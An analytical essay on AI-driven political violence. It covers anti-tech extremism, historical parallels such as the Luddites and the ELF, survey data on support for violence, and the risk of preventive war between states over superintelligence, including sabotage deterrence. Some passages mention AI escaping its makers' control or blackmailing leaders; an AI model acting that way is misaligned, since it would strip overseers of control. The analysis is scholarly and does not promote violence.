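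Analysts disagree about whether AI has created a new ideology or only given old ones a new target. Tech Policy Press argues that hostility to technology used to be a minor part of other causes and that AI is turning it into a worldview of its own. Lubrano found this hostility mainly, but not only, within three existing movements: insurrectionary anarchism, which favours immediate attacks on the state and capitalism; eco-extremism, which uses violence in defence of wild nature; and eco-fascism, which combines environmentalism with the racism of the far right. GNET's article allows for both possibilities, and the cases seem to support this. The European saboteurs come from older movements, while Moreno-Gama, if the allegations are true, seems to have been worried mainly about AI. However, his is only one case, and his lawyer says that he was psychotic.

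### Harm without an author

Lubrano's scheme helps sort grievances, but it does not explain why an angry person would attack one target and not another. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who also studies political violence, has proposed an explanation he calls the "accountability gap". When an AI system helps make a decision, many people contribute to the result and no one person clearly chose it. A company may replace a worker with software without any executive singling that worker out. An algorithm may reject a benefits claim because of design choices made months earlier by engineers who knew nothing about the claimant. Both people have suffered a real loss, but neither can easily say who caused it.

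Research on political violence suggests that discontent is more likely to turn into action when people can name a culprit. But Veilleux-Lepage argues that people who cannot tell who caused a harm may instead turn on whoever or whatever makes AI visible to them, such as a chief executive, a councillor who approved a data centre, or the building itself. He also expects some danger from inside the industry, from workers displaced by automation and from AI researchers who come to believe that their work is wrong.

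The idea is plausible, but it does not fit the two best-known attacks especially well, because in both cases the attacker could connect the target directly to the grievance. Someone who thinks that building advanced AI will cause human extinction can easily find people to blame, since a few companies are openly trying to build it and Altman runs one of them. Gibson had publicly supported a particular project in his district. A better example of the accountability gap would be a person who lost a job or benefit to an algorithm and then attacked an engineer who had nothing to do with it.

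Veilleux-Lepage offers a theory based on historical comparisons and a handful of early cases, and does not claim to have tested it. He does not predict how much violence there will be or when. He also does not regard violence as inevitable or distrust of AI as a sign of extremism. In his account, earlier grievances turned violent when people saw a tangible harm and also believed they had no lawful way left to address it.

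He thinks both conditions are becoming more common. The American evidence for the second is mixed. Opponents of data centres can go to council meetings and vote, and in 2026 New York State announced a temporary halt to building them. People who fear extinction have achieved less. They have gathered many signatures, but no country has banned superintelligence.

### The dispute over a label

Counterterrorism specialists used to worry mainly about extremists using AI, for instance to produce propaganda or plan attacks. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that this focus is still necessary but has overshadowed the danger that extremists will attack AI itself. According to ValueTheMarkets, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have begun using "anti-tech violent extremism" as a category in their reports on domestic extremism.

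A separate category could stop analysts from classifying the next attacker like Ted Kaczynski as an environmental extremist. It should also exclude most critics of AI, because its name includes the word "violent". But ValueTheMarkets, a financial news site, describes the category as applying to people who oppose AI "intensely", and a great many of those people break no law. The site also cites an analysis in which New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warns that rapid progress in AI could set off large protests and civil unrest in big cities. Large protests are legal, so their organisers have some reason to worry when an agency that investigates terrorism discusses protests together with attacks.

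American police have arrested scores of people for protesting or defying officials at local meetings, according to Wilkins. Some may have broken the meeting's rules, but that is much less serious than shooting at a councilman's house. A database that recorded both as incidents of anti-technology extremism would make the movement look far larger and more dangerous than it is.

Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also building a system to track anti-AI activism. Other firms are hiring counterterrorism experts, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, and SpaceX, which also develops AI, paid Musk's private security firm $4 million in one year, twice as much as two years earlier. It is reasonable for companies to protect their staff after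 the events of April 2026, but a system that tracks activists could easily affect lawful critics, which guards at the door do not.

Two of the researchers who take anti-technology violence most seriously, Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage, told The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, that nobody should equate organised opposition to data centres or calls for regulation with extremism. Lubrano thinks that ignoring or repressing such concerns could make violence more likely, because it would confirm what the most radical people already say. Veilleux-Lepage criticised technology executives who treat new rules as a concession to extremists, and said that many in the industry had reacted in the wrong way to New York's pause on data centres.

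## Could scattered attacks grow into an organised rebellion?

A rebellion over AI would need thousands of people to coordinate their attacks, which so far have come from individuals and small groups acting on their own. The Luddites, who broke machines in England between 1811 and 1816, came closer to this than any other opponents of a technology.

### The Luddites

In March 1811, framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated machines called frames, began breaking into workshops and smashing the frames. They signed threatening letters as Ned Ludd, a leader who did not exist. They objected to employers who cut their rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. The bands often smashed these employers' frames and left others in the same village alone. They had no quarrel with the stocking frame itself,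 which was more than two hundred years old and provided their living.

Early in 1812 the movement spread north, to trades where machines really were replacing people. In Yorkshire it was joined by croppers, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. They attacked the frames that did the same job with much less labour. Crowds in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked mills that used steam-powered looms.

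Hardly any of these workers could vote, and trade unions were illegal, but many had tried lawful means. The croppers had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against some of the new machinery, and in 1809 Parliament repealed the laws instead. In 1812 the knitters got a bill to regulate their trade through the House of Commons, but the Lords rejected it.

They were well organised locally. Men swore secret oaths, wore masks and sometimes drilled at night, and for months their neighbours refused to name them despite large rewards. But each trade and district acted largely on its own, and historians have found no national command.

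In their first year, the Luddites destroyed about a thousand of the roughly 25,000 knitting frames in the Midlands. In April 1812 more than a hundred men attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, where the owner and a handful of soldiers and workmen held them off and fatally wounded two attackers. Later that month, croppers (workers who finished woollen cloth) shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

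The government sent about 12,000 troops. Eric Hobsbawm pointed out in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) that this was more than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's army. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, over Lord Byron's objections, and later that year made it a capital crime to administer certain secret oaths. The authorities hanged eight people at Lancaster in 1812 and seventeen at York in January 1813, and transported others to Australia.

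The movement probably faded because of economic improvements as well as repression. In June 1812 the government lifted trade restrictions that had damaged exports, bread became cheaper after the good harvest of 1813, and some Midlands employers raised pay rates. A last burst of attacks came in 1816, when men destroyed more than fifty lace machines at a factory in Loughborough, whose owner then moved the business to Devon.

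Historians disagree about how near this came to revolution. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), thought parts of the movement were close to insurrection, while Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), saw mainly an industrial dispute. The army's behaviour supports Thomis's view. The troops as a whole obeyed orders, although one soldier at Rawfolds refused to fire on the attackers and a court martial sentenced him to 300 lashes. In 1817 a few hundred men from the Derbyshire village of Pentrich and its neighbours, some of them probably former Luddites, marched to overthrow the government. A government spy had assured them that the rest of the country was rising too. They scattered when they met a small party of cavalry.

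### Two later campaigns

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, sent or planted sixteen bombs over seventeen years without gaining an accomplice. He nonetheless wrote as if he belonged to a group, telling *The New York Times* in April 1995 that "We call ourselves anarchists", in a letter quoted in HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*. That year he offered to stop killing people if a major newspaper printed his manifesto, which treats technology as a single system that people no longer control. *The Washington Post* printed it, his brother recognised the ideas and the phrasing, and the FBI arrested him in 1996. He became influential only much later. Kaczynski said that he had nobody willing to spend substantial time doing research for him until 2011. The books and websites he inspired have since gained hundreds of thousands of followers, according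 to HSToday, but very few of them have attacked anyone.

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) had more members and did far more damage. It was a network of small cells without a headquarters or a membership list, and it overlapped with the Animal Liberation Front (ALF). In 1998, ELF members burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing $12 million in damage. HSToday counts more than 189 arson and vandalism attacks by the two groups over three decades and puts their combined damage at nearly $43 million over six years. The FBI told Congress in 2002 that the two groups had committed over 600 criminal acts since 1996. The total depends heavily on whether one includes minor vandalism, but nobody died in any of the attacks.

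This loose structure made the ELF hard to infiltrate, but it protected members less once one of them talked. In an investigation called Operation Backfire, the FBI persuaded a man from the Oregon cell behind the Vail fire to wear a recorder while visiting old friends, and several of those it arrested then informed on the rest. HSToday credits the operation and the wider crackdown after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with greatly reducing the movement in the United States.

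The two campaigns failed to grow for different reasons. Kaczynski's willingness to kill put off many people who might have agreed with him, and he could not recruit without risking exposure. The ELF avoided killing and did recruit, but its cells met in secret and burned empty buildings at night, so sympathisers had no public group to join.

### What makes a rebellion last

Political scientists have compared countries where civil wars broke out with countries where they did not. The best-known of these studies, *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2002), covers 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. It counts a conflict as a civil war only if an organised group fought a state and the fighting killed at least 1,000 people in total, at least 100 a year on average, and at least 100 on each side. The Basque separatists' campaign in Spain and France does not qualify, according to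 Stanford University's summary of the research, because it had killed 836 people in three decades. Opponents of AI could therefore kill hundreds of people over decades without the conflict counting as a civil war under this definition.

Fearon and Laitin found 122 civil wars, a rate of 1.85 per country per century. Thirteen were wars against colonial rule. Of the other 109, only two were in the West.

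Fearon and Laitin found that civil war is easier to predict from the conditions that help a small armed band survive than from people's grievances. These conditions are a poor and badly organised state, political instability, rough terrain and a large population to hide in. Foreign bases, money and training also help rebels. Among countries with similar incomes, democracies were no safer from civil war than dictatorships, and countries that discriminated against minority languages or religions were no more likely to have one. Fearon and Laitin say that grievances do motivate rebels but are too common to predict a war.

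Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, using about 45 wars since 1960, also found that economic conditions predict war better than grievances do, but they put more weight on whether rebels can find money and recruits. If AI puts millions of people out of work while making a country richer, their account implies a higher risk of war, because people without jobs are easier to recruit. On Fearon and Laitin's account the risk could fall, because they treat income mainly as a sign of how capable the police and administration are, and a government that taxes a booming AI industry can afford to strengthen both.

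Other researchers think these studies dismiss grievances too quickly because they measure grievances across whole countries. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min looked at individual ethnic groups instead. Groups shut out of government were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. This is good evidence that political exclusion matters, but it applies poorly to opponents of AI, who belong to every party and some of whom hold office.

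Opposition to AI does not meet the other conditions well either. It has many organisations, but almost all are lawful. The closest thing to a sustained armed campaign is in Berlin, where the Volcano Group has attacked infrastructure at least seven times, according to HSToday, including the power cut of January 2026. Power lines are hard to guard, so a few people can attack them without a mass movement, and the group doesn't seem to be building one.

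An organised rebellion would also struggle to raise money. Rebels in poor countries often fund themselves by selling coca or diamonds, or by "taxing" villages they control. People who robbed a data centre could sell the chips, but this wouldn't give them a steady income. A foreign government is a more likely source of money. In October 2025 a British court sentenced Dylan Earl to 17 years for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse on behalf of Russia's Wagner Group. A state that wanted to slow down a rival's AI industry could pay for similar attacks. Hired arsonists can do a lot of damage, but they are a poor basis for a rebellion because they have no commitment to the cause and leave when the money stops.

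Territory is even harder to find. Kaczynski hid alone for years in a cabin in Montana, but an armed band has to eat, train and recruit, and in a rich country its phones, cars and bank cards leave a trail. On state weakness, Stanford University gives a threshold of $6,500 in national income per person, below which the risk is high. Income per person in the United States is more than ten times that threshold.

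A strong state can still split, as the United States did. In October 1859 John Brown and 21 followers seized a federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start a slave uprising. Marines ended the raid within two days. The Civil War began eighteen months later because southern states seceded, and those states already had governments, tax collectors and militias. Brown's raid helped cause the secession by convincing many white Southerners that the North meant to destroy them.

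Attacks on AI could have a similar effect if the federal government and a group of states were already close to fighting over it. Suppose several states ordered their data centres to shut down, the federal government ordered the centres to keep running, and governors sent the National Guard to enforce their states' orders. A single murder could then do great harm. This seems a more plausible route to civil war than a steady rise in arson, but it depends on politicians choosing to fight, and so far they have taken their disputes over AI to court.

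Lubrano argued in a May 2025 article for the ICCT that opposition to technology could soon become a major driver of political violence. Even if he is right, a rebellion may not follow, because groups such as the Volcano Group can become more numerous and more deadly and still have no territory, no army and little public support.

### What people say in surveys

The most direct evidence is the survey, published in *Terrorism and Political Violence* in 2026, that linked fear of technology to support for political violence. GNET quotes its finding of a "robust association" but doesn't say how strong the link is. A robust association holds up when researchers analyse the data in different ways, but it can still be weak.

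Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have surveyed the same large group of Americans about political violence every year since 2022. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 8,248 adults. The researchers asked whether violence, defined as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury, was justified to advance each of 20 political objectives, such as stopping police violence. More than a third of respondents said it was "usually" or "always" justified for at least one of them.

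A single survey question can produce an alarming figure. PRRI (2026), a research organisation that studies religion and politics, asked whether things had gone so far off track that patriots "may have to resort to violence" to save the country, and one in five Americans agreed. The numbers are much lower when researchers ask about particular acts or about what people would do themselves, as UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) and Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025) show.

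| What American adults said | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political objectives | 35.6% | Wintemute and colleagues |
| Patriots may have to use violence to save the country | 20% | PRRI |
| It is acceptable to share the location of the politician who does the most harm | Nearly 20% | Good Authority |
| I am very or completely willing to injure someone for a political objective | 2.0% of strong Democrats, 1.4% of MAGA Republicans | UC Davis Health |
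| I am very or completely willing to kill someone for a political objective | 1.4% of strong Democrats, 1.5% of MAGA Republicans | UC Davis Health |
| I support murdering a political opponent | About 3% before the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, 1% after | Good Authority |

The top figure depends partly on how many objectives are counted. In 2024, 26.2% of respondents thought violence was justified for at least one of 17 objectives. When Wintemute and colleagues counted 20 objectives for the same year, the figure was 32.3%.

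People also interpret survey questions differently. In Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?*, an AI interviewer asked respondents what they had meant, and many had understood "use of force" as legal action, removing a president from office or a non-violent role for the army. Others barely read the question, and Sean Westwood, who directs the Polarization Research Lab, showed with colleagues in 2022 that these inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates of support for political violence. His lab's 2025 report, *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat*, puts support for acts such as partisan murder below 1%.

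Even the answers about personal willingness are far too high to be taken literally. If 1.5% of American adults were really prepared to kill for a political cause, there would be about four million such people, or about 54,000 for each of the 74 attacks and foiled plots that ISD counted for 2025. Carrying out an attack is harder and riskier than ticking a box, because it requires a target, a weapon and a plan, and the attacker will probably go to prison.

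Support for violence also seems to have fallen since. Rachel Kleinfeld, who studies political violence, reports in *Good News on Political Violence* (2026) that support dropped on 51 of the 53 measures in the Davis survey by the middle of 2026. Recorded threats against local officials fell too, although the group that collects those figures asked her to use them with caution. She sees a little evidence that people have turned their anger from politicians to other targets, such as data centres, but doesn't think this explains much of the fall.

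Low public support is less reassuring in a weak state because, as Fearon and Laitin point out, a small number of rebels can sustain an insurgency where conditions suit them. In a strong state, such a small group is more likely to end up like the ELF.

### Permits, lawsuits and bills

People who oppose AI today can vote and form unions, which the Luddites could not, and they have had some success. Data Center Watch reported in 2025 that residents had helped block $18 billion of American data centre projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. For the following three months, it put the combined figure at $98 billion. These totals overstate how much the opponents have stopped, because a delayed project may still go ahead. But some towns and counties have imposed temporary bans, like the one New York announced for the whole state.

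People who fear superintelligence have turned to the courts and to Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *Claims Journal*, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication *Transformer*, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

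There is some evidence that outlets like these reduce violence. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* summarises a study in which people who said "I gave up on politics" tended to become more supportive of political violence, while those whose finances had improved tended to become less so. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in four European countries that linked such support to a feeling that one's group is shut out of society. The strength of the link depended on how people felt about politics. These findings are correlations, and they concern approval of violence, which is far from committing it.

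The Counter Extremism Project recommends giving communities a real say before anyone builds a data centre. It wants developers to disclose how much power and water the centre will use, and residents to have an accessible way to appeal. It also wants companies and governments to name a person responsible when an AI system makes a harmful decision. These measures are easier to justify than, say, a new police power, because they are worth having even if they prevent no violence.

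The opposing worry is that concessions teach people that violence works, as it sometimes does. Hobsbawm called some machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" because workers used it to force employers to negotiate, and the Midlands knitters did get higher rates for a while. In *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), Jakana Thomas found that rebel groups in African civil wars were more likely to get negotiations and concessions when they carried out more terrorist attacks. But in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 terrorist groups and found that they achieved only 7% of their policy goals. The studies are partly about different things. It is much easier to get a government to negotiate than to change its policy, and the rebel groups Thomas studied already had armies.

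Opponents of data centres had lawfully blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion more than a year before someone shot at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis, so those decisions cannot have been a reward for the shooting. A council would reward violence if it now dropped a project because its members had received death threats. It would also do so if it approved every project to prove that it wasn't afraid, and this persuaded peaceful opponents that meetings were a waste of time. The safest course for a council is to judge projects by their effects on water, noise and electricity bills, as it would have done before the threats, and to leave the threats to the police.

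Local decisions like these don't address the fears of people who expect AI to kill everyone, and the other outlets may not satisfy them either. A lawsuit can take longer than the time they believe is left, and they may see a regulator with weak powers as a way of putting off the decision. But violence is a poor remedy too, because burning one company's data centre would not stop its competitors at home and abroad. Only governments could stop them all.

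## Could governments go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence?

A government can pass a law to close data centres in its own country but not in a rival's, so if it thinks a rival is close to building superintelligence, it has to negotiate, try to build it first, or use force.

Analysts in Washington now discuss force openly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on US-China rivalry from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, wants the American government to plan for extreme measures in case China comes close to AGI first. These include military strikes on the data centres that train and run the system. He also wants the government to start preparing drills, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes calls strikes the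 most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, thinks it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres over what China might or might not do with them later (quoted in the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, 2026).

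Such an attack could begin a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive war is a response to an attack that seems imminent. Karl Mueller, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but that preventive war usually is not. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

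### Why governments fight when a deal would cost less

James Fearon, whose work with David Laitin on civil wars came up earlier, set out the bargaining model of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War kills people and destroys property, so two governments have more to share if they don't fight. If one of them would win a war over a province 80% of the time, the other could hand over roughly 80% of what the province is worth, and both would save the cost of fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to include a reason why the two sides did not agree on something like this. Fearon considered three:

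- **Private information.** Each government knows more than its opponent about its own army and its own willingness to fight, and it has a motive to exaggerate both. The two may then disagree about who would win, and each may refuse terms that the other considers generous.
- **Commitment problems.** One side will later have the power and the motive to break the deal, and no court or police force can make it keep its word.
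- **Indivisible stakes.** Some things, such as a holy site, are hard to split. Fearon thought this rarely explains a war by itself, because governments can usually add money or other concessions, or even draw lots.

Private information could easily be a problem with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had disabled some of its weapons.

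Two states could agree that neither will build superintelligence, or that they will control it together, even though sole possession of it looks indivisible because only one of them can have it. It is harder to say whether either would trust the other to keep such an agreement, which is a commitment problem.

### A war that both sides would rather avoid

Two states divide one prize now and another later, each worth 1. One state is in decline, with an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance later. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and whoever wins a war now takes both prizes.

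If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and the rising state can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the rising state can offer it at most the whole first prize now, worth 1. Later, the rising state could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting over the second prize, so it will insist on at least 0.7 and leave the declining state no more than 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to the declining state, so it attacks.

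Both states would prefer a deal in which the declining state took 0.8 of each prize. The declining state would get 1.6 in total instead of 1.5, and the rising state would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But when they came to divide the second prize, the rising state would break its promise, because it could get 0.7 by fighting and only 0.2 by keeping the deal. The declining state can see this from the start. Neither government has misjudged the other or wants a war for its own sake.

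This result is quite fragile. Changing any one of the assumptions can be enough to keep the peace:

| Change to the example | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | Does the declining state attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Its chance of winning falls only to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | No |
| War costs each side 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | No |
| War settles only the first prize, and the decline happens anyway | 1.0 | 1.3 | No |
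| There is only an even chance that the decline will happen | 1.5 | 1.6 | No |

In the last row, the state that may decline can still get up to 0.9 of the second prize if it does not decline. With these numbers, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of decline is above two in three.

### From the Terrans to the superpowers

De Garis's Terrans are like the declining state, since they expect to have no chance once artilects exist. Both camps would be better off with a bargain than with billions of deaths. For example, the Cosmists could build their artilects far from Earth and promise that the machines would leave people alone. But the Terrans would refuse because nobody could enforce the promise, not even the Cosmists, who would be no match for their own machines.

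De Garis's argument for a first strike therefore has the same form as the example, but it has a weakness, shown in the fourth row of the table. If new groups of Cosmists form after each defeat, as he expected, the war leaves the second prize unsettled, so starting it is a poor choice.

Between states, the promise would be about how the winner of the race would treat everyone else. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to destroy them as independent countries. They see two difficulties. First, a penalty that would restrain the United States today, such as a damaged reputation, might matter little to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Second, a president who sincerely promised restraint could leave office, or could come to like the idea of dominance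 once it was within reach.

They are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what will happen, as real governments are. To fear trampling, a rival has to believe that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it for conquest. For the combined probability to reach the example's two-in-three threshold, the rival would have to think each claim about 87% likely, assuming the earlier ones were true. The real threshold may be lower, because a government that expected to lose everything would take bigger risks. If the rising state could seize the whole second prize later, the example's threshold would fall to 44%, but the rival would still have to think each claim about 76% likely.

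### Four variables

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) use a framework of four variables to examine how these pressures would apply to AGI in three scenarios. Clark (2025) quotes a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

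An expected shift in the balance of power is most dangerous when it is large, fast and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that has fallen behind can expect to catch up. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, but they also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Fearon makes the same point about weapons in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. An AI might design a superb swarm of drones, but someone still has to build the factories and retrain the army.

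A government gains little from an attack that its rival can recover from in a few months. If AGI requires a few gigantic data centres, bombing or sabotaging them might delay it considerably. But if developers can spread the work over many sites, or if a better algorithm lets them use less computing power, an attacker might have to attack repeatedly.

A government that attacks a rival's AI project could face retaliation, lost trade and a wider war. These risks depend on the method, since a computer virus that ruins a training run is much less likely to start a war than a missile strike.

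Leaders who think conflict is inevitable, because they expect a stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands, have less to lose by fighting early. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, when leaders who saw their strategic position as desperate started a disastrous war.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

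A country that already had AGI may be more likely to start such a war than one that was behind, even though the country behind has more to fear. The leader would know what AGI was worth, whereas its rival would have to go to war based on a forecast. The leader might also have better weapons for an attack. The closest historical case is still reassuring. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent Americans wanted to use them before the Soviet Union built its own, but President Truman refused.

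In this framework, leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. Rendall and colleagues report Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. If that were their plan, they would have no reason to bomb the laboratories they were learning from.

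### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of attack could itself prevent a race to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

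The paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state trying to get superintelligence for itself will either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a motive to stop the project. They could first covertly sabotage training runs and, if that failed, physically attack the data centres. The paper argues that any government that understood this would not make the attempt.

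This proposal has some advantages. Most forms of sabotage kill nobody, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to cut corners on safety to finish first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that such deterrence could prevent a race and the harm it would cause. They are unsure whether governments should pursue it, partly because a state that had to carry out its threat might fire missiles at a data centre and start a nuclear war.

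Michael Mazarr, who also works at RAND, raises more basic doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He sees no obvious point at which to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. A government might wait too long for a clear signal or, if it were nervous, find a reason to attack in every new model. He also doesn't think spies could learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war.

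*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes China as a competent actor with advanced espionage, and American AI projects as too poorly protected to keep it out. This is plausible, but it only partly answers Mazarr. Stolen test results would show what a laboratory's current model can do, but the decision to attack depends on what the next model will be able to do, which the laboratory itself may not know.

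Mazarr also doubts that either superpower could carry out the threat, arguing that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Under MAIM, each side would always need to be ready to strike first. He and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

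Governments could reduce the problem of thresholds by agreeing on them in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow "Protective Actions" against a state that was developing superintelligence. These could include narrowly targeted airstrikes, but only after diplomacy had failed, and the attacks would have to stop once the threat was gone. The draft deals more with the Terrans' fear that the machine itself will be deadly than with the fear that a rival will use it for conquest. A written rule would give a suspect government fair warning, but it would also give a hostile one a legal excuse for an attack it already wanted to make. The draft tries to prevent this by describing when force is acceptable.

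Game theorists disagree about how easily governments could cooperate instead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The prospects for cooperation worsen when the model includes powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes. They improve when it includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that does not do what its makers want.

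In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) see the race to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which a government would prefer to hold back as long as it was confident that its rival was holding back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would build superintelligence even if it were certain that its rival would not. Which dilemma governments face depends largely on how much they fear losing control of superintelligence. The more they fear this, the less they gain by cheating, and the more useful inspections become.

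### What nuclear weapons change

The case for a preventive attack assumes that a country with superintelligence could defeat one without it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by comparing an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction worth D. The attacker also pays a fixed cost, I, in either case. Attacking is worthwhile only if

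V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose that D is 100 and I is 1. The prize must then be worth more than 102 if the strike has an even chance of working, and more than 910 if it has a one-in-ten chance. When the target can reliably hit back, π is very small and hardly any prize is worth the risk. In the paper's AGI race, the leader faces no comparable restraint, because the loser cannot hit back against a winner that dominates it in every field.

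Fearon rejects this assumption. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country with nuclear weapons would remain extremely dangerous to attack even if its enemy had superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion, and the enormous American advantage in wealth and weapons has not made North Korea stop building bombs. An even bigger advantage from AGI would not obviously change this.

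To escape retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them after launch. Fearon doubts it could do either. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at nearly the same moment, using thousands of parts that nobody could test together beforehand. Even a highly intelligent AI could not estimate the odds of success with much confidence. A perfect missile shield would not rule out retaliation, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs.

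Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he thinks that in such a world nuclear weapons might not even be among the five biggest problems.

If he is right, nuclear weapons discourage preventive war by making an attack more dangerous and by giving the weaker country less to fear from waiting. China would not be helpless against an American superintelligence if it could still destroy American cities, so it would have less reason to risk a nuclear war to stop the US from building one. This is a strong argument, and the best reason to think that the two superpowers would not fight over AGI alone. It is weaker when applied to crises. Fearon expects the main danger to come when two countries are already close to war over something else and each begins to fear that the other will strike first.

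His argument also depends on governments believing it. Mueller points out that leaders may act on a false belief that a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear weapons. Two other authors in the collection disagree about how to prevent this. Sarah Kreps prefers a faster and more open race, because she thinks the most dangerous period is when nobody knows what anyone else has. Miles Brundage expects speed to make governments and companies careless. Kreps is probably right that uncertainty is dangerous, but a faster race would leave inspectors and diplomats less time to reduce it.

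### Strikes on nuclear programmes

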